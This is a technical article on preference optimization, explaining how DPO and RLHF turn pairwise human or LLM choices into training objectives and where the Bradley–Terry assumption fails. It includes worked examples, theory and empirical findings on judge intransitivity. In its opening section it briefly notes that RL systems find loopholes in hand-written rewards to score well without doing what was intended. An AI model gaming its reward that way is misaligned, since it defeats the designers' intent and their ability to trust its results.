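# Preference optimization without the Bradley–Terry assumption

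## How pairwise choices become a training objective

Preference optimization is a stage of language model training in which developers adjust the model towards the responses that people prefer. The training data is a large set of comparisons, in each of which someone reads two responses to the same request and picks the better one. Most of the standard methods, including the widely used direct preference optimization (DPO), use the Bradley–Terry model to turn these picks into a training signal. This statistical model of paired comparisons assumes that every response has one score and that the difference between two scores determines how often people prefer one response to the other. Critics argue that the assumption distorts what the language model learns, and they have proposed replacements. Researchers disagree about whether the replacements remove the distortion or only shift it elsewhere.

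Researchers use comparisons because nobody knows how to write down what a good answer is. In ordinary reinforcement learning (RL), a designer supplies a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, and the system learns by trial and error to raise that number. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes how systems find loopholes in hand-written rewards that let them score well without doing what the designer intended. In 2011, two research groups independently proposed learning from qualitative feedback such as pairwise preferences. The approach later became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it became famous with ChatGPT.

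### Choices and preference probabilities

A prompt x is the text a user gives the model, and a response y is the model's complete reply. A policy π is the model treated as a probability distribution, so π(y | x) is the probability of producing y in answer to x. Preference training starts from a reference policy, π_ref, normally a model that has already learned to follow instructions by imitating good examples. The two responses in each comparison come from a comparison distribution μ, which may be the reference policy or a mixture of other models. An annotator, which can be a person or a language model, chooses between them. Lambert (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a strong language model now picks the winner in most of the popular datasets for DPO-like methods.

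Annotators who see the same pair of responses don't always choose the same one. The preference probability p(y ≻ y' | x) is the chance that a randomly drawn annotator prefers y to y' for the prompt x. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) defines it as an average over people, counting 1 for each person who prefers y and 0 otherwise. A recorded label is then a single random draw that favors y with that probability.

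Under this definition, all the randomness comes from which person answers, but people also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged response pairs again after three days and preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. Agreement was 73.9% when they had first called one response much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. If every choice were an independent draw with a preference probability of 0.8, two draws would agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, so the choices were quite noisy, though the sample was small. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) gives a more extreme example from PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot responses. One annotator scored the same neutral answer to a question about Kanye West 87 one time and 54 another.

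People disagree with each other to a similar extent. In *TaP* (2025), human annotators agreed on nearly 80% of a sample of response pairs, above the 60–75% usual elsewhere. Agreement depends heavily on how much the responses differ in quality. In *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), two judges comparing machine-written summaries agreed 65% of the time when both systems were strong and 87% when one was much weaker.

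A preference probability of 0.8 can therefore describe either a population in which everyone wavers or one in which four-fifths firmly hold one view and one-fifth firmly hold the opposite. The training objectives derived below depend only on p, so they treat the two populations identically, even if a developer would want to treat them differently.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model in 1952, and chess ratings use the same formula on another scale. For a given prompt, it gives each response a score r(y), which the RLHF literature calls a reward, and sets

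p(y ≻ y') = σ(r(y) − r(y')), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

This formula and those that follow omit the prompt x because each applies to one prompt at a time. The logistic function σ is the model's link function, which turns a score difference into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a gap of 1.386, the natural logarithm of 4, gives 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. Inverting the formula shows that the score gap equals the log-odds of the preference, log[p/(1 − p)]. A preference of 0.99 therefore needs a gap of about 4.6, and no finite gap yields a preference of exactly 1. The predictions depend only on score differences, so adding 10 to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change them.

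### Fitting a reward and then maximizing it

The older method of training a model on comparisons has two stages. In the first, developers fit a reward model, usually a copy of the language model with an extra layer that outputs one number. They minimize the average of −log σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l)) over the dataset, where r is the reward model's score, y_w is the response the annotator chose, and y_l is the one rejected. This fits a Bradley–Terry model by maximum likelihood, with a neural network computing the scores.

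In the second stage they look for the policy that maximizes

E[r(y)] − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the average is over responses y from π. The second term is a penalty on departure from the reference policy. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, again over responses from π, of log[π(y)/π_ref(y)]; it is zero when the two policies coincide and positive otherwise. The regularization strength τ sets the price of departing. (Many papers, including that of Rafailov and colleagues, write β for it.) Without the penalty the policy could wander off to strange text on which the reward model is inaccurate, or collapse onto one high-scoring response.

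This problem has an exact solution. Dividing the objective by τ and reversing its sign turns it into the minimization, over π, of the average of

log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] − r(y)/τ.

Now let Z be the sum of π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/τ) over all possible responses, and define a new policy

π_opt(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/τ) / Z.

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The quantity to minimize can be written as KL(π ‖ π_opt) − log Z. Log Z does not depend on π, and the KL term reaches its minimum, zero, only at π = π_opt. So the best policy is the reference policy reweighted by exp(r(y)/τ).

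Suppose the reference policy gives two responses equal probability and the first scores 1.386 higher, so that four in five annotators prefer it. With τ = 1, the optimal policy favors the first response by 4 to 1, matching the annotators' split. With τ = 2, the odds are 2 to 1. With τ = 0.1, the default in the experiments of Rafailov and colleagues, they are 4¹⁰ to 1, or about a million to one. The objective does not require the policy to reproduce the annotators' split, and at common settings the policy almost always favors the response a clear majority prefers over the other.

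The solution is hard to use directly because Z is a sum over every text the model could write. Developers instead approximate it with reinforcement learning. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy. This requires running several large models at once and a lot of tuning.

### Deriving the DPO loss

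DPO reaches the same optimum without a separate reward model and without generating text during training. The derivation starts by solving the closed form for the reward. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(y) = τ log[π_opt(y)/π_ref(y)] + τ log Z.

Any reward function can be written this way in terms of its own optimal policy. The troublesome Z is still there, but it is the same number for every response to a given prompt. In the difference between two rewards it cancels:

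r(y) − r(y') = τ log[π_opt(y)/π_ref(y)] − τ log[π_opt(y')/π_ref(y')].

The argument so far holds for any reward function and assumes nothing about how annotators choose. Bradley–Terry enters at the next step, where σ turns the reward difference into a preference probability. Z drops out because this probability depends on the rewards only through their difference, and the logistic link function determines the shape of the resulting loss. A different link function applied to the same difference would also eliminate Z but would lead to a different loss.

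The right-hand side has a convenient short form. For any policy π, the log-ratio gap is

h(y, y') = log[π(y)/π(y')] − log[π_ref(y)/π_ref(y')].

It measures how far training has raised the log-odds of y over y' relative to the reference policy, and it is zero before training begins. The product τh is the implied reward gap, the difference in reward that would make the current policy optimal. Replacing the unknown optimal policy with the one in training, and fitting by maximum likelihood as before, gives the DPO loss:

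L = −E[log σ(τ h(y_w, y_l))],

with the average over the recorded comparisons. All it requires is the probability of each response under two models, and those are cheap to compute.

A preference of 0.8 requires an implied reward gap τh of 1.386. At τ = 0.1, h is therefore 13.86, the same million-fold change in odds as in the example above. The change per token is much smaller, because the log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens (the word fragments that the model produces one at a time). A shift of 13.86 spread over 200 tokens is about 0.07 per token.

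Each comparison in the dataset pulls the log-probability of y_w up and that of y_l down, with a weight of τσ(−τh). The weight starts at τ/2, falls to 0.2τ when the implied preference reaches 0.8, and never reaches zero. Since the loss depends only on the gap, it doesn't prevent either probability from falling. According to Lambert, both often fall in practice, the rejected response's faster, which leaves more probability for text that is neither a chosen nor a rejected response in the data.

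In the original experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as the two-stage method. With GPT-4 as the judge, its summaries of Reddit posts beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO. Later comparisons have mostly favored the two-stage method. In the November 2026 revision of the book, Lambert puts DPO and its variants slightly behind RL methods but reports that developers of leading models still use them extensively because they are simple. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, sort the dozens of variants by where the training data come from, by how they keep the policy near the reference, and by preference model, which is the subject of the argument over Bradley–Terry.

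The derivation also assumes that the policy can be any probability distribution over responses, but a neural network with a limited number of parameters can represent only some of them. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that this limitation can make DPO harmful even when annotators follow Bradley–Terry perfectly and the data are unlimited. In the paper's example, three responses have rewards 2, 3 and 1, and the policy has a single parameter, which can raise the first response's probability only by lowering the second's. If most comparisons are between the first and third responses, DPO correctly learns that the first is better than the third, but in doing so it lowers the probability of the second, which has the highest reward. Average reward ends up lower than before training. A failure of DPO in practice is therefore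 not, by itself, evidence against Bradley–Terry.

### Population loss and empirical loss

The DPO loss exists in two versions, and much of the later dispute turns on the difference between them. The population loss uses the true preference probabilities:

−E[p(y ≻ y') log σ(τh(y, y')) + (1 − p(y ≻ y')) log σ(−τh(y, y'))],

with pairs from the comparison distribution μ. Nobody can compute it, but it shows what DPO would select given unlimited data. For a single pair, setting the derivative to zero gives σ(τh) = p, so the implied reward gap equals the log-odds of the preference. If p is 0.8, the loss is lowest at τh = 1.386 and rises on both sides.

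The empirical loss, which developers minimize in practice, replaces p with observed choices. Gopalan and colleagues treat the number of wins for y in a fixed number of comparisons as a binomial draw. With three annotators and a true preference of 0.8, the observed share can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, and all three annotators will choose y with probability 0.8³, or about 51%. With one annotator per pair, the share is always 0 or 1. Azar and colleagues observe that such shares are common in real datasets. The criticism that DPO overfits starts from the fact that their log-odds are infinite.

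More data brings the empirical loss closer to the population loss, but it does not correct a wrong choice model. An unrestricted policy can match the log-odds of every pair only if a single set of scores reproduces them all, as Bradley–Terry assumes. Otherwise, the policy that minimizes the loss is a compromise among pairs, with more weight on those compared frequently. Fitting a separate reward model first does not avoid this error. Azar and colleagues prove that this two-stage method has the same optimal policy as DPO whether or not Bradley–Terry is true, provided that the Bradley–Terry fit has a finite solution.

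## What the Bradley–Terry assumption says and how it can fail

The Bradley–Terry formula assumes that each response has a single score and that a logistic function converts the difference between two scores into a preference probability. DPO also assumes that the policy can represent those scores. Critics who call DPO misspecified may mean that any one of these three assumptions is wrong, and the remedy depends on which one they mean.

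A method that assumes Bradley–Terry can go wrong in four ways. The link function may have the wrong shape. The log-odds of preferring A to B and B to C may not sum to the log-odds of preferring A to C, in which case no set of scores reproduces them. Annotators may each follow Bradley–Terry but differ in taste, so their pooled choices don't follow it. Finally, suitable scores may exist that the policy cannot express. These cases overlap, since mixed tastes and a wrong link function both produce log-odds that don't add up.

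### Why a consistent order is not enough

Suppose annotators prefer A to B with probability 0.8, and B to C with probability 0.8. Under Bradley–Terry, each of these pairs has a score gap of 1.386, and the gap between A and C is their sum, so annotators must prefer A to C with probability 16/17, or about 0.94. Now suppose they prefer A to C with probability 0.8 as well. The order is still consistent, because a large majority favors the higher-ranked response in every comparison, but no Bradley–Terry model fits these probabilities. Careless labeling could produce this pattern. If everyone agreed on the order but one label in five was wrong, annotators would choose the better response in every pair with probability 0.8, however far apart the two responses were in quality.

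A different link function would not help. Any strictly increasing link assigns equal score gaps to equal preference probabilities, so A would have to score as far above C as above B. B and C would then have the same score, and annotators would have to split evenly between them.

*The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) sets out the standard grades of consistency. Suppose the preferences for A over B and for B over C are both at least one half. Weak stochastic transitivity requires the preference for A over C to be at least one half as well. The moderate version requires it to be at least the smaller of the other two preferences, and the strong version at least the larger. Every model that applies an increasing link to score differences satisfies the strong version, but preferences can satisfy the strong version without fitting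 any such model, as when all three are 0.8. Researchers who count cycles or test for strong stochastic transitivity can therefore miss violations of Bradley–Terry.

A wrong link function by itself is a milder fault. Louis Thurstone's 1927 model uses the cumulative normal distribution where Bradley–Terry uses the logistic function. Given the same two preferences of 0.8, it predicts 0.954 for A over C instead of 0.941. Scores still exist and rank the responses correctly, but the gaps between them change. A preference of 0.99 requires 3.3 times the gap of a preference of 0.8 under the logistic link, and 2.8 times under the normal one. This matters in training because the optimal policy depends exponentially on reward gaps.

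### Groups with different tastes

The Bradley–Terry model can fit each annotator's preferences perfectly but fail to fit their pooled preferences. Suppose 60% of annotators mildly prefer A to C and C to B, with scores of log 9 for A, log 3 for C and 0 for B. The other 40% strongly prefer B to C and C to A, with scores of log 81 for B, log 9 for C and 0 for A. If each comparison goes to a random annotator, A beats B about 54% of the time, B beats C 51% of the time, and C beats A 51% of the time. No single set of Bradley–Terry scores can produce this cycle.

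| Preference | Mild group (60%) | Firm group (40%) | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.900 | 0.012 | 0.545 |
| B over C | 0.250 | 0.900 | 0.510 |
| C over A | 0.250 | 0.900 | 0.510 |

The pooled preferences form a cycle, with a majority for A over B, for B over C and for C over A. This happens because the logistic function flattens towards its ends. In the firm group, the gap between B and A is twice the gap between C and A, but the probability rises only from 0.90 to 0.99. In the mild group, doubling the gap raises the probability from 0.75 to 0.90. The mild group, which is larger, therefore outweighs the firm one only in the comparison where both groups see the widest gap. Two groups of equal size could not produce a cycle, because the pooled majority would always favor the response with the higher total of the two groups' scores. Their pooled log-odds would still generally not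 be additive.

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, with at least three annotators whose rankings follow certain random models, the probability of at least one preference cycle among n responses approaches one exponentially fast as n grows. The theorem covers only whether a cycle exists, and a single cycle with 51% majorities would hardly affect training.

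In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) measure how pooling annotators' preferences affects a reward model's loss. They assume that each annotator follows Bradley–Terry and split the model's excess loss exactly into two parts. The first is the information lost when the model represents different responses identically. The second is the misfit that remains because no single score reproduces the pooled preferences. In their example, annotators prefer the first of three responses to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first, each with probability 2/3. A representation that does not distinguish the first response from the third must predict 0.5 for that pair. A finer representation can distinguish all three, but no scores can then reproduce the full cycle of preferences.

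Dong and colleagues conclude that a richer representation can make a reward model worse. On the Jester, Sushi and MT-Bench preference datasets, the total loss was often lowest at an intermediate representation size. The theory supports a weaker conclusion. If nothing restricts how the model turns its representation into scores, a finer representation can always reproduce the scores of a coarser one, so with unlimited data the lowest achievable total loss cannot rise. The loss was presumably lowest at an intermediate size because the data were limited or the scoring functions were restricted.

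### Triangle curl

Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, measure the failure to add up by going around triangles. Write f(y, y') for the log-odds of preferring y to y'. The triangle curl of three responses is

f(y₁, y₂) + f(y₂, y₃) + f(y₃, y₁).

If f is a difference of scores, each score appears in the curl of a triangle once with a plus and once with a minus, so the curl is zero. Conversely, if the curl of every triangle is zero, we can fix any response y₀ and define the score of y as f(y, y₀). The triangle y, y', y₀ then gives f(y, y') = f(y, y₀) − f(y', y₀), which is a difference of scores. So Bradley–Terry holds exactly when the curl of every triangle is zero.

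The triangle with three consistent preferences of 0.8 has a curl of 1.386. The two-group cycle in the table has a curl of only 0.26, so by this measure it is much closer to Bradley–Terry, even though its preferences cannot be put in a consistent order. If annotators followed Thurstone's model in the example above, the curl would be −0.26, about the same magnitude as the cycle's. Curl therefore measures how badly Bradley–Terry fits, but it is not enough to determine the cause.

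Wills and colleagues then bound the damage to the loss. Let I be the average squared curl over triples of responses from the comparison distribution μ. Let s*(y) be the average log-odds of y against an opponent from μ. Of all possible scores, s* gives the differences closest to the true log-odds in mean square. The lowest excess loss that a class of models can reach is then at most

(1/8) min E[(Δs − Δs*)²] + I/24,

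where Δ denotes the difference in score between two responses and the minimum is over the scores that the class can express. Excess loss is the amount by which the population loss exceeds that of a predictor free to choose the right probability for every pair separately.

The constants come from the logistic loss, whose second derivative never exceeds 1/4, so an error of e in the log-odds raises the expected loss by at most e²/8. The mean squared error is the sum of the model's mean squared distance from s* and the mean square of the part of f that no score difference can reproduce, which is I/3. Multiplying I/3 by 1/8 gives I/24.

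A larger network reduces only the first term. Wills and colleagues prove that, for networks with rectified linear units (a standard type), increasing depth and width can bring this term arbitrarily close to zero. The quantity I depends on the preferences and on which responses the developer compares, not on the network. Because an upper bound alone does not show that the error persists, they also prove a lower bound. If all true and predicted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ, the excess loss is at least δ²I/6, whatever the size of the model.

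In the cycle of 2/3 preferences, I is about 0.96 if μ gives each of the three responses equal probability. By symmetry, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three the same score, and its excess loss is 0.038. The bounds on this loss are 0.018 and 0.040, so the upper bound is nearly exact here. The lower bound is much less informative when preferences are lopsided. At δ = 0.01, it is less than a fifty-thousandth of I, and the theory excludes preferences of exactly 0 or 1. A small excess loss also limits how often the model ranks a pair in the wrong order.

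### What a misspecified fit recovers

When no scores fit, maximum likelihood still returns some. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show which ones. Up to constants that do not depend on the model, the Bradley–Terry loss equals

Σ w(y, y') KL(p ‖ q),

summed over pairs of responses. Here p is the true preference probability for the pair, q is the model's prediction, and w(y, y') is the share of comparisons that involve the pair, whichever response wins. The KL divergence between two such probabilities is p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log[(1 − p)/(1 − q)]. The fit is thus a projection: the Bradley–Terry model closest to the truth, with more weight on the pairs that annotators see more often.

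The triangle of 0.8 preferences shows how the weights affect the fit. If annotators compare all three pairs equally often, the best fit predicts 0.725 for A over B, 0.725 for B over C and 0.875 for A over C. If they compare A with C ten times as often as each of the other pairs, the predictions become 0.675, 0.675 and 0.812. If they never compare A with C, the model matches the other two preferences exactly and predicts 0.94 for A over C. The annotators' preferences are the same in all three cases. If the Bradley–Terry model were correct, the choice of pairs would affect only how quickly the estimates converge.

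The compromise also depends on the measure of distance. In *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026) study leaderboards and warn that Bradley–Terry scores are biased when the link function is wrong or the model class is too small. One alternative they give fits score differences to the log-odds by least squares, which recovers the Bradley–Terry scores whenever that model is true. On the 0.8 triangle with equal weights, least squares gives 0.716, 0.716 and 0.864, which differ slightly from the maximum-likelihood values. Another is the average win rate, which is meaningful even without a latent score. Changing the loss while keeping one score per response therefore shifts the error without removing it.

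Pukdee and colleagues also characterize the data that Bradley–Terry can represent exactly. It can do so if and only if the ratio of how often y beats y' to how often y' beats y has the form h(y)/h(y') for some positive function h. Drawing the winning and losing responses independently, the winner from a distribution p₊ and the loser from p₋, guarantees this. The score is then log[p₊(y)/p₋(y)]. Conversely, some process of this kind can generate any preferences that fit Bradley–Terry.

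Developers can meet this condition deliberately, for example by taking every chosen response from a strong model and every rejected one from a weak model. The Bradley–Terry assumption then holds for a reason that has little to do with human judgment. The score measures how much more likely the strong model is than the weak one to write a given response, so a stylistic habit of the strong model raises the score even if readers dislike it.

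### When the policy cannot express the reward

A policy with too few adjustable parameters can cause a similar projection error even when the annotators' preferences have zero curl. Gopalan and colleagues prove that DPO selects the rewards closest to the true reward among those its policy class can imply, with closeness again measured by KL divergence weighted by comparison counts. Their example with three responses, whose rewards are 2, 3 and 1, shows how far off the result can be.

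In that example the reference policy is uniform, and the trained policy gives the three responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. The implied rewards, up to a constant, are τθ, −τθ and 0. The true gap between the first and third responses is 1. If nearly all comparisons involve that pair, DPO sets τθ close to 1. The implied gap between the first and second responses is then 2, although the true gap is −1. The model predicts that 88% of annotators prefer the first response to the second, but only 27% do. At τ = 1, average reward falls from 2 to about 1.85. If annotators had compared all three pairs equally often, the fitted θ would have been negative, and the best response would have gained probability. Two-stage training with an accurate reward model cannot lower average reward in this way, because its second stage maximizes reward directly over the available policies.

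Gopalan and colleagues propose a fix called AuxDPO, which adds two adjustable numbers per training example to the loss, one to the implied reward of each response. A penalty pushes these numbers towards combinations that would not alter the reinforcement learning update if they were part of the reward. The numbers can then account for the part of the true reward that the policy cannot express, which would otherwise distort the policy. The supporting theory is local and applies when τ is large enough to keep the policy near the reference.

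Training Llama-3.1-8B on a general preference dataset raised its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of difficult multiple-choice questions, from 25.4% to 27.1% with DPO and to 39.3% with AuxDPO. When the training data came from MMLU-Pro itself, accuracy was 46.6% with DPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO. The main comparison scored whether the model gave the better response the higher probability, and AuxDPO beat DPO in all twelve combinations of model, dataset and training setting.

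Experiments on AuxDPO do not establish that limited capacity explains its whole gain. If limited capacity were the problem, AuxDPO should help most when few parameters can move. Gopalan and colleagues report a significant advantage when they train only the last layer or a small adapter, but the advantage was still present when they trained every parameter, and it was larger on unfamiliar data than on familiar data. AuxDPO also has two free numbers per example, which can fit individual odd labels, so some of the gain may come from that.

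Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, raise a different objection, that DPO can leave a policy favoring the worse response if the reference policy is poor. Suppose the reference policy favors the worse response by 20 to 1, and 80% of annotators prefer the better one. At τ = 1, the DPO optimum multiplies the odds of the better response by 4, so the policy still favors the worse one by 5 to 1. With unlimited Bradley–Terry data, two-stage training has the same optimum, although Yang and colleagues argue that the two methods have different objectives in this case. They accept that two-stage training also ends up favoring the worse response. The KL penalty causes this, so a better choice model would not prevent it.

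### How often real choices violate the assumption

Language models label most of the popular preference datasets, so their consistency as judges matters. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked two OpenAI models to compare answers from trios of chatbots. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences violated transitivity on 4.0% of instructions when the three chatbots differed clearly in strength and on 8.5% when they were close. GPT-3.5-Turbo's preferences violated it on 21–23% in both cases, close to the 25% that coin flips would produce. Part of the inconsistency came from position bias, a tendency to favor a response because of where it appears in the prompt.

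Xu and colleagues also measured something close to triangle curl. They used Bradley–Terry to predict each preference in a trio from the other two and recorded how far the prediction was from the judge's actual preference. This distance was roughly twice as large for GPT-3.5-Turbo as for GPT-4-Turbo. When they averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all instructions, no cycles remained among 20 chatbots, but the win rates still did not fit Bradley–Terry exactly. Even so, ranking the chatbots by Bradley–Terry scores from a full tournament agreed better with human votes than ranking them by win rate against one fixed opponent.

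Later measurements fall in the same range. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports transitivity violation rates on long-form answers of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) also finds fewer violations for GPT-4o than for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, and almost none when the judge scores each response separately. The last result follows partly from the scoring method, because comparing average scores cannot produce a cycle. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) summarizes the literature as showing that intransitivity is common, depends on the model and the task, and is worse for weaker judges.

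These rates look more or less alarming depending on whether one counts triples or documents. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four models judge the coherence of eight summaries of each of 30 documents. Only 0.8–4.1% of triples were cyclic, but between a third and a half of the documents contained at least one cycle. Eight summaries make 56 triples, so even at the 0.8% rate, cycles scattered at random would appear in about 36% of documents. For the least consistent judge, random scatter would have produced cycles in 90% of documents, but only 50% had them, so its cycles were clustered in a few hard documents. Reversing judgments to remove the cycles did not reliably bring the rankings closer to human ones, and Gupta and Kumar describe the violations as sparse noise.

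Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, dispute the noise explanation. They had seven open-weight models repeatedly compare every pair of 50 items on each of four tasks, varying the wording and the order. The tasks were to choose the funnier joke, the larger city, the longer-lived isotope and the person a runaway car should hit. Violations of strong stochastic transitivity were larger than any single ordering with independent noise would produce, even with wording and order held fixed. Preferences can violate Bradley–Terry without violating strong stochastic transitivity, so this is a stricter test of whether Bradley–Terry fails.

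A mixture of up to five Bradley–Terry orderings often predicted held-out pairs better than a single ordering, with the largest gains on the isotopes and the car dilemmas. The factual tasks show that such a mixture doesn't necessarily reflect different values. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third among the 50 cities in some of its orderings and 41st in its dominant one, which reflects confusion about a fact. Chawla and colleagues also acknowledge that noise correlated across comparisons could look like several orderings.

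The same method gives more direct evidence of pooled tastes in people. It separated human answers to the car dilemmas into three orderings. One, with 59% of the weight, favored children and pregnant women. Another, with 26%, favored doctors and executives over them, and the third, with the remaining 15%, resembled neither. People probably differ less over the wording of an email than over these stark moral choices.

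The largest body of human judgments about language models comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two anonymous chatbots. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (Tang, Wang and Jin, 2025) tested whether Bradley–Terry could have generated these votes and rejected it (p = 0.001), as it did for seven datasets from chess, tennis and other games. Yet Elo ratings, which give each chatbot a single score, predicted the next vote slightly better than methods that can represent cycles. Their average loss was 0.6607, against 0.6611 for a method with several numbers per chatbot and 0.6619 for one that estimates each pair separately. With about 23,000 votes per chatbot, even a small violation of Bradley–Terry is detectable. However, these results average each chatbot over many prompts, which can hide disagreements about individual responses, and DPO learns from comparisons between individual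 responses.

In simulations, Tang and colleagues found that the richer methods did better than the simpler model when each player had many games but worse when data were sparse, because estimating the extra parameters added more error than using the wrong model did. Preference datasets with one label per pair are about as sparse as comparison data can be.

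## The argument that DPO overfits near-certain preferences

When each pair of responses gets only one label, every preference in the data looks unanimous. Azar and colleagues argue that the KL penalty then has no effect on what DPO finally learns. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some preferences are certain, and many more look certain because every recorded label for the pair favors the same response.
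2. The logistic link gives a probability of 1 only when the score gap is infinite.
3. DPO converts the score gap directly into policy log-odds, since h equals the gap divided by τ.
4. An infinite gap divided by any τ is still infinite, so the losing response ends up with a probability of zero, however strong the regularization.

The table below gives the gaps for four preferences. The last two columns show how often the trained policy would favor the winner over the loser if the reference policy gave them equal probability.

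| Preference p | Implied reward gap τh | Log-ratio gap h | Winner's share at τ = 1 | Winner's share at τ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.20/τ | 55% | 50.5% |
| 0.80 | 1.39 | 1.39/τ | 80% | 53% |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 4.60/τ | 99% | 61% |
| 1 | infinite | infinite | 100% | 100% |

At τ = 10, the policy stays fairly close to the reference when the preference is 0.99, but the reference has no effect when the preference is 1. Even if only one annotator in a million dissented, the winner's share would be just 80%. So for true preferences, the argument holds only when the preference is exactly 1, since a larger τ can keep the policy near the reference for anything less.

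### The three-response experiment

Azar and colleagues tested the argument on a policy that chooses among three responses, A, B and C, using one adjustable number for each. The data contained one label per pair: A beat B, B beat C, and A beat C. They trained the policy with DPO for 18,000 steps of Adam, a standard optimizer, and repeated the run with ten random seeds. At every τ they tried, the policy ended up always choosing A. Policies trained with IPO, the bounded alternative they propose, stayed closer to the reference policy as τ rose.

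DPO behaves this way because the labels rank the responses consistently. Once the policy's gaps agree with that ranking, widening them all in proportion lowers the loss on all three labels, so the loss has no minimum at any finite gap.

Three labels are very weak evidence for such an extreme policy. If annotators were indifferent among the responses and each label were a coin flip, six of the eight possible outcomes would still form a consistent order. Three times out of four, DPO would therefore train the policy to always give a single, arbitrary response. The other two outcomes are cycles, in which each response wins once and loses once. In those cases, the DPO loss is lowest at the reference policy.

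Azar and colleagues also ran a larger version with 1,000 equally good responses and 1,000 random comparisons. In data like these, about 230 responses appear only as winners and about 230 only as losers. DPO concentrated the policy on a few of the responses that had only won, and raising τ did little to prevent this.

### The complaint about log-odds

A separate objection applies even when no preference is certain. If Bradley–Terry holds, a response's score minus the average score of its opponents equals its average log-odds of beating them. The DPO optimum therefore maximizes average log-odds, minus the KL penalty. Log-odds rise steeply as a probability approaches 1, so moving a preference from 0.98 to 0.99 adds 0.70, while moving it from 0.50 to 0.51 adds 0.04. The first change adds as much to the objective as moving a preference from 0.50 to 0.67.

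Whether this is a fault depends on what the preference probability means. If it is the share of people who prefer a response, each improvement adds one person in a hundred, and there is no obvious reason to value the last few people more. If all annotators perceive the same quality with logistic noise, going from 0.98 to 0.99 takes a large gain in quality, and log-odds measure that gain correctly.

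Azar and colleagues illustrate the problem with four responses. The fourth beats each of the others with probability 0.75. The first beats the second with probability 0.99 but loses to the third with probability 0.75. They report that DPO picks the first response at τ = 0.1 and attribute this to the 0.99 preference. However, the stated preferences do not explain the result. The average log-odds against the other three responses are 1.10 for the fourth and only 0.80 for the first, so even an objective based on log-odds favors the fourth.

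DPO does not maximize average log-odds here either, because Bradley–Terry does not fit these preferences. If annotators compare all pairs equally often, the DPO loss is lowest when each response's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. The fitted scores then rank the responses by average win rate, and the fourth response again comes first. The reported choice presumably has another cause, perhaps the way pairs were sampled. The complaint about log-odds is therefore strongest when Bradley–Terry is true.

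### Whether any preference is certain

A true preference equals 1 only if no annotator would ever choose the other response, even by mistake. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) trained simulated robots and Atari players on people's choices between short video clips. The paper assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, however different the clips are. Under this assumption, no preference can exceed 0.95, which has log-odds of 2.94. With enough labels per pair, DPO's gaps would be finite and τ would work as intended.

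Jiang, Huang and Wei (2024) write in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* that preferences are deterministic in most cases. This first premise is a fair description of recorded labels, but it is much less safe as a claim about annotators, who often change their minds when they judge the same pair twice.

A single label can produce an infinite fitted gap between two responses, even when Bradley–Terry is exactly true. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example with three responses whose scores are 1, 0 and 0. Annotators compare the first with the second 1,000 times but the first with the third only once. That one label favors the first response with probability 0.73, which makes the fitted gap infinite in the first response's favor. With probability 0.27 it favors the third, and the policy then moves entirely to that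 worse response because the gap is infinite in the wrong direction.

The second premise is true, but it isn't specific to Bradley–Terry. The normal link in Thurstone's model also approaches 1 without reaching it, so the same data would produce infinite gaps. Adding Christiano and colleagues' 10% error rate to the model's predictions would not prevent this. The predictions could never exceed 0.95, but fitting unanimous labels would still push them as close to 0.95 as possible, which again takes an infinite gap.

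### What happens to the winner

The third premise concerns only the ratio of the two probabilities, so both can fall. In the three-response experiment, driving the probabilities of B and C to zero left all the probability on A. A language model can produce countless responses that are not in the data, so probability can move to those instead.

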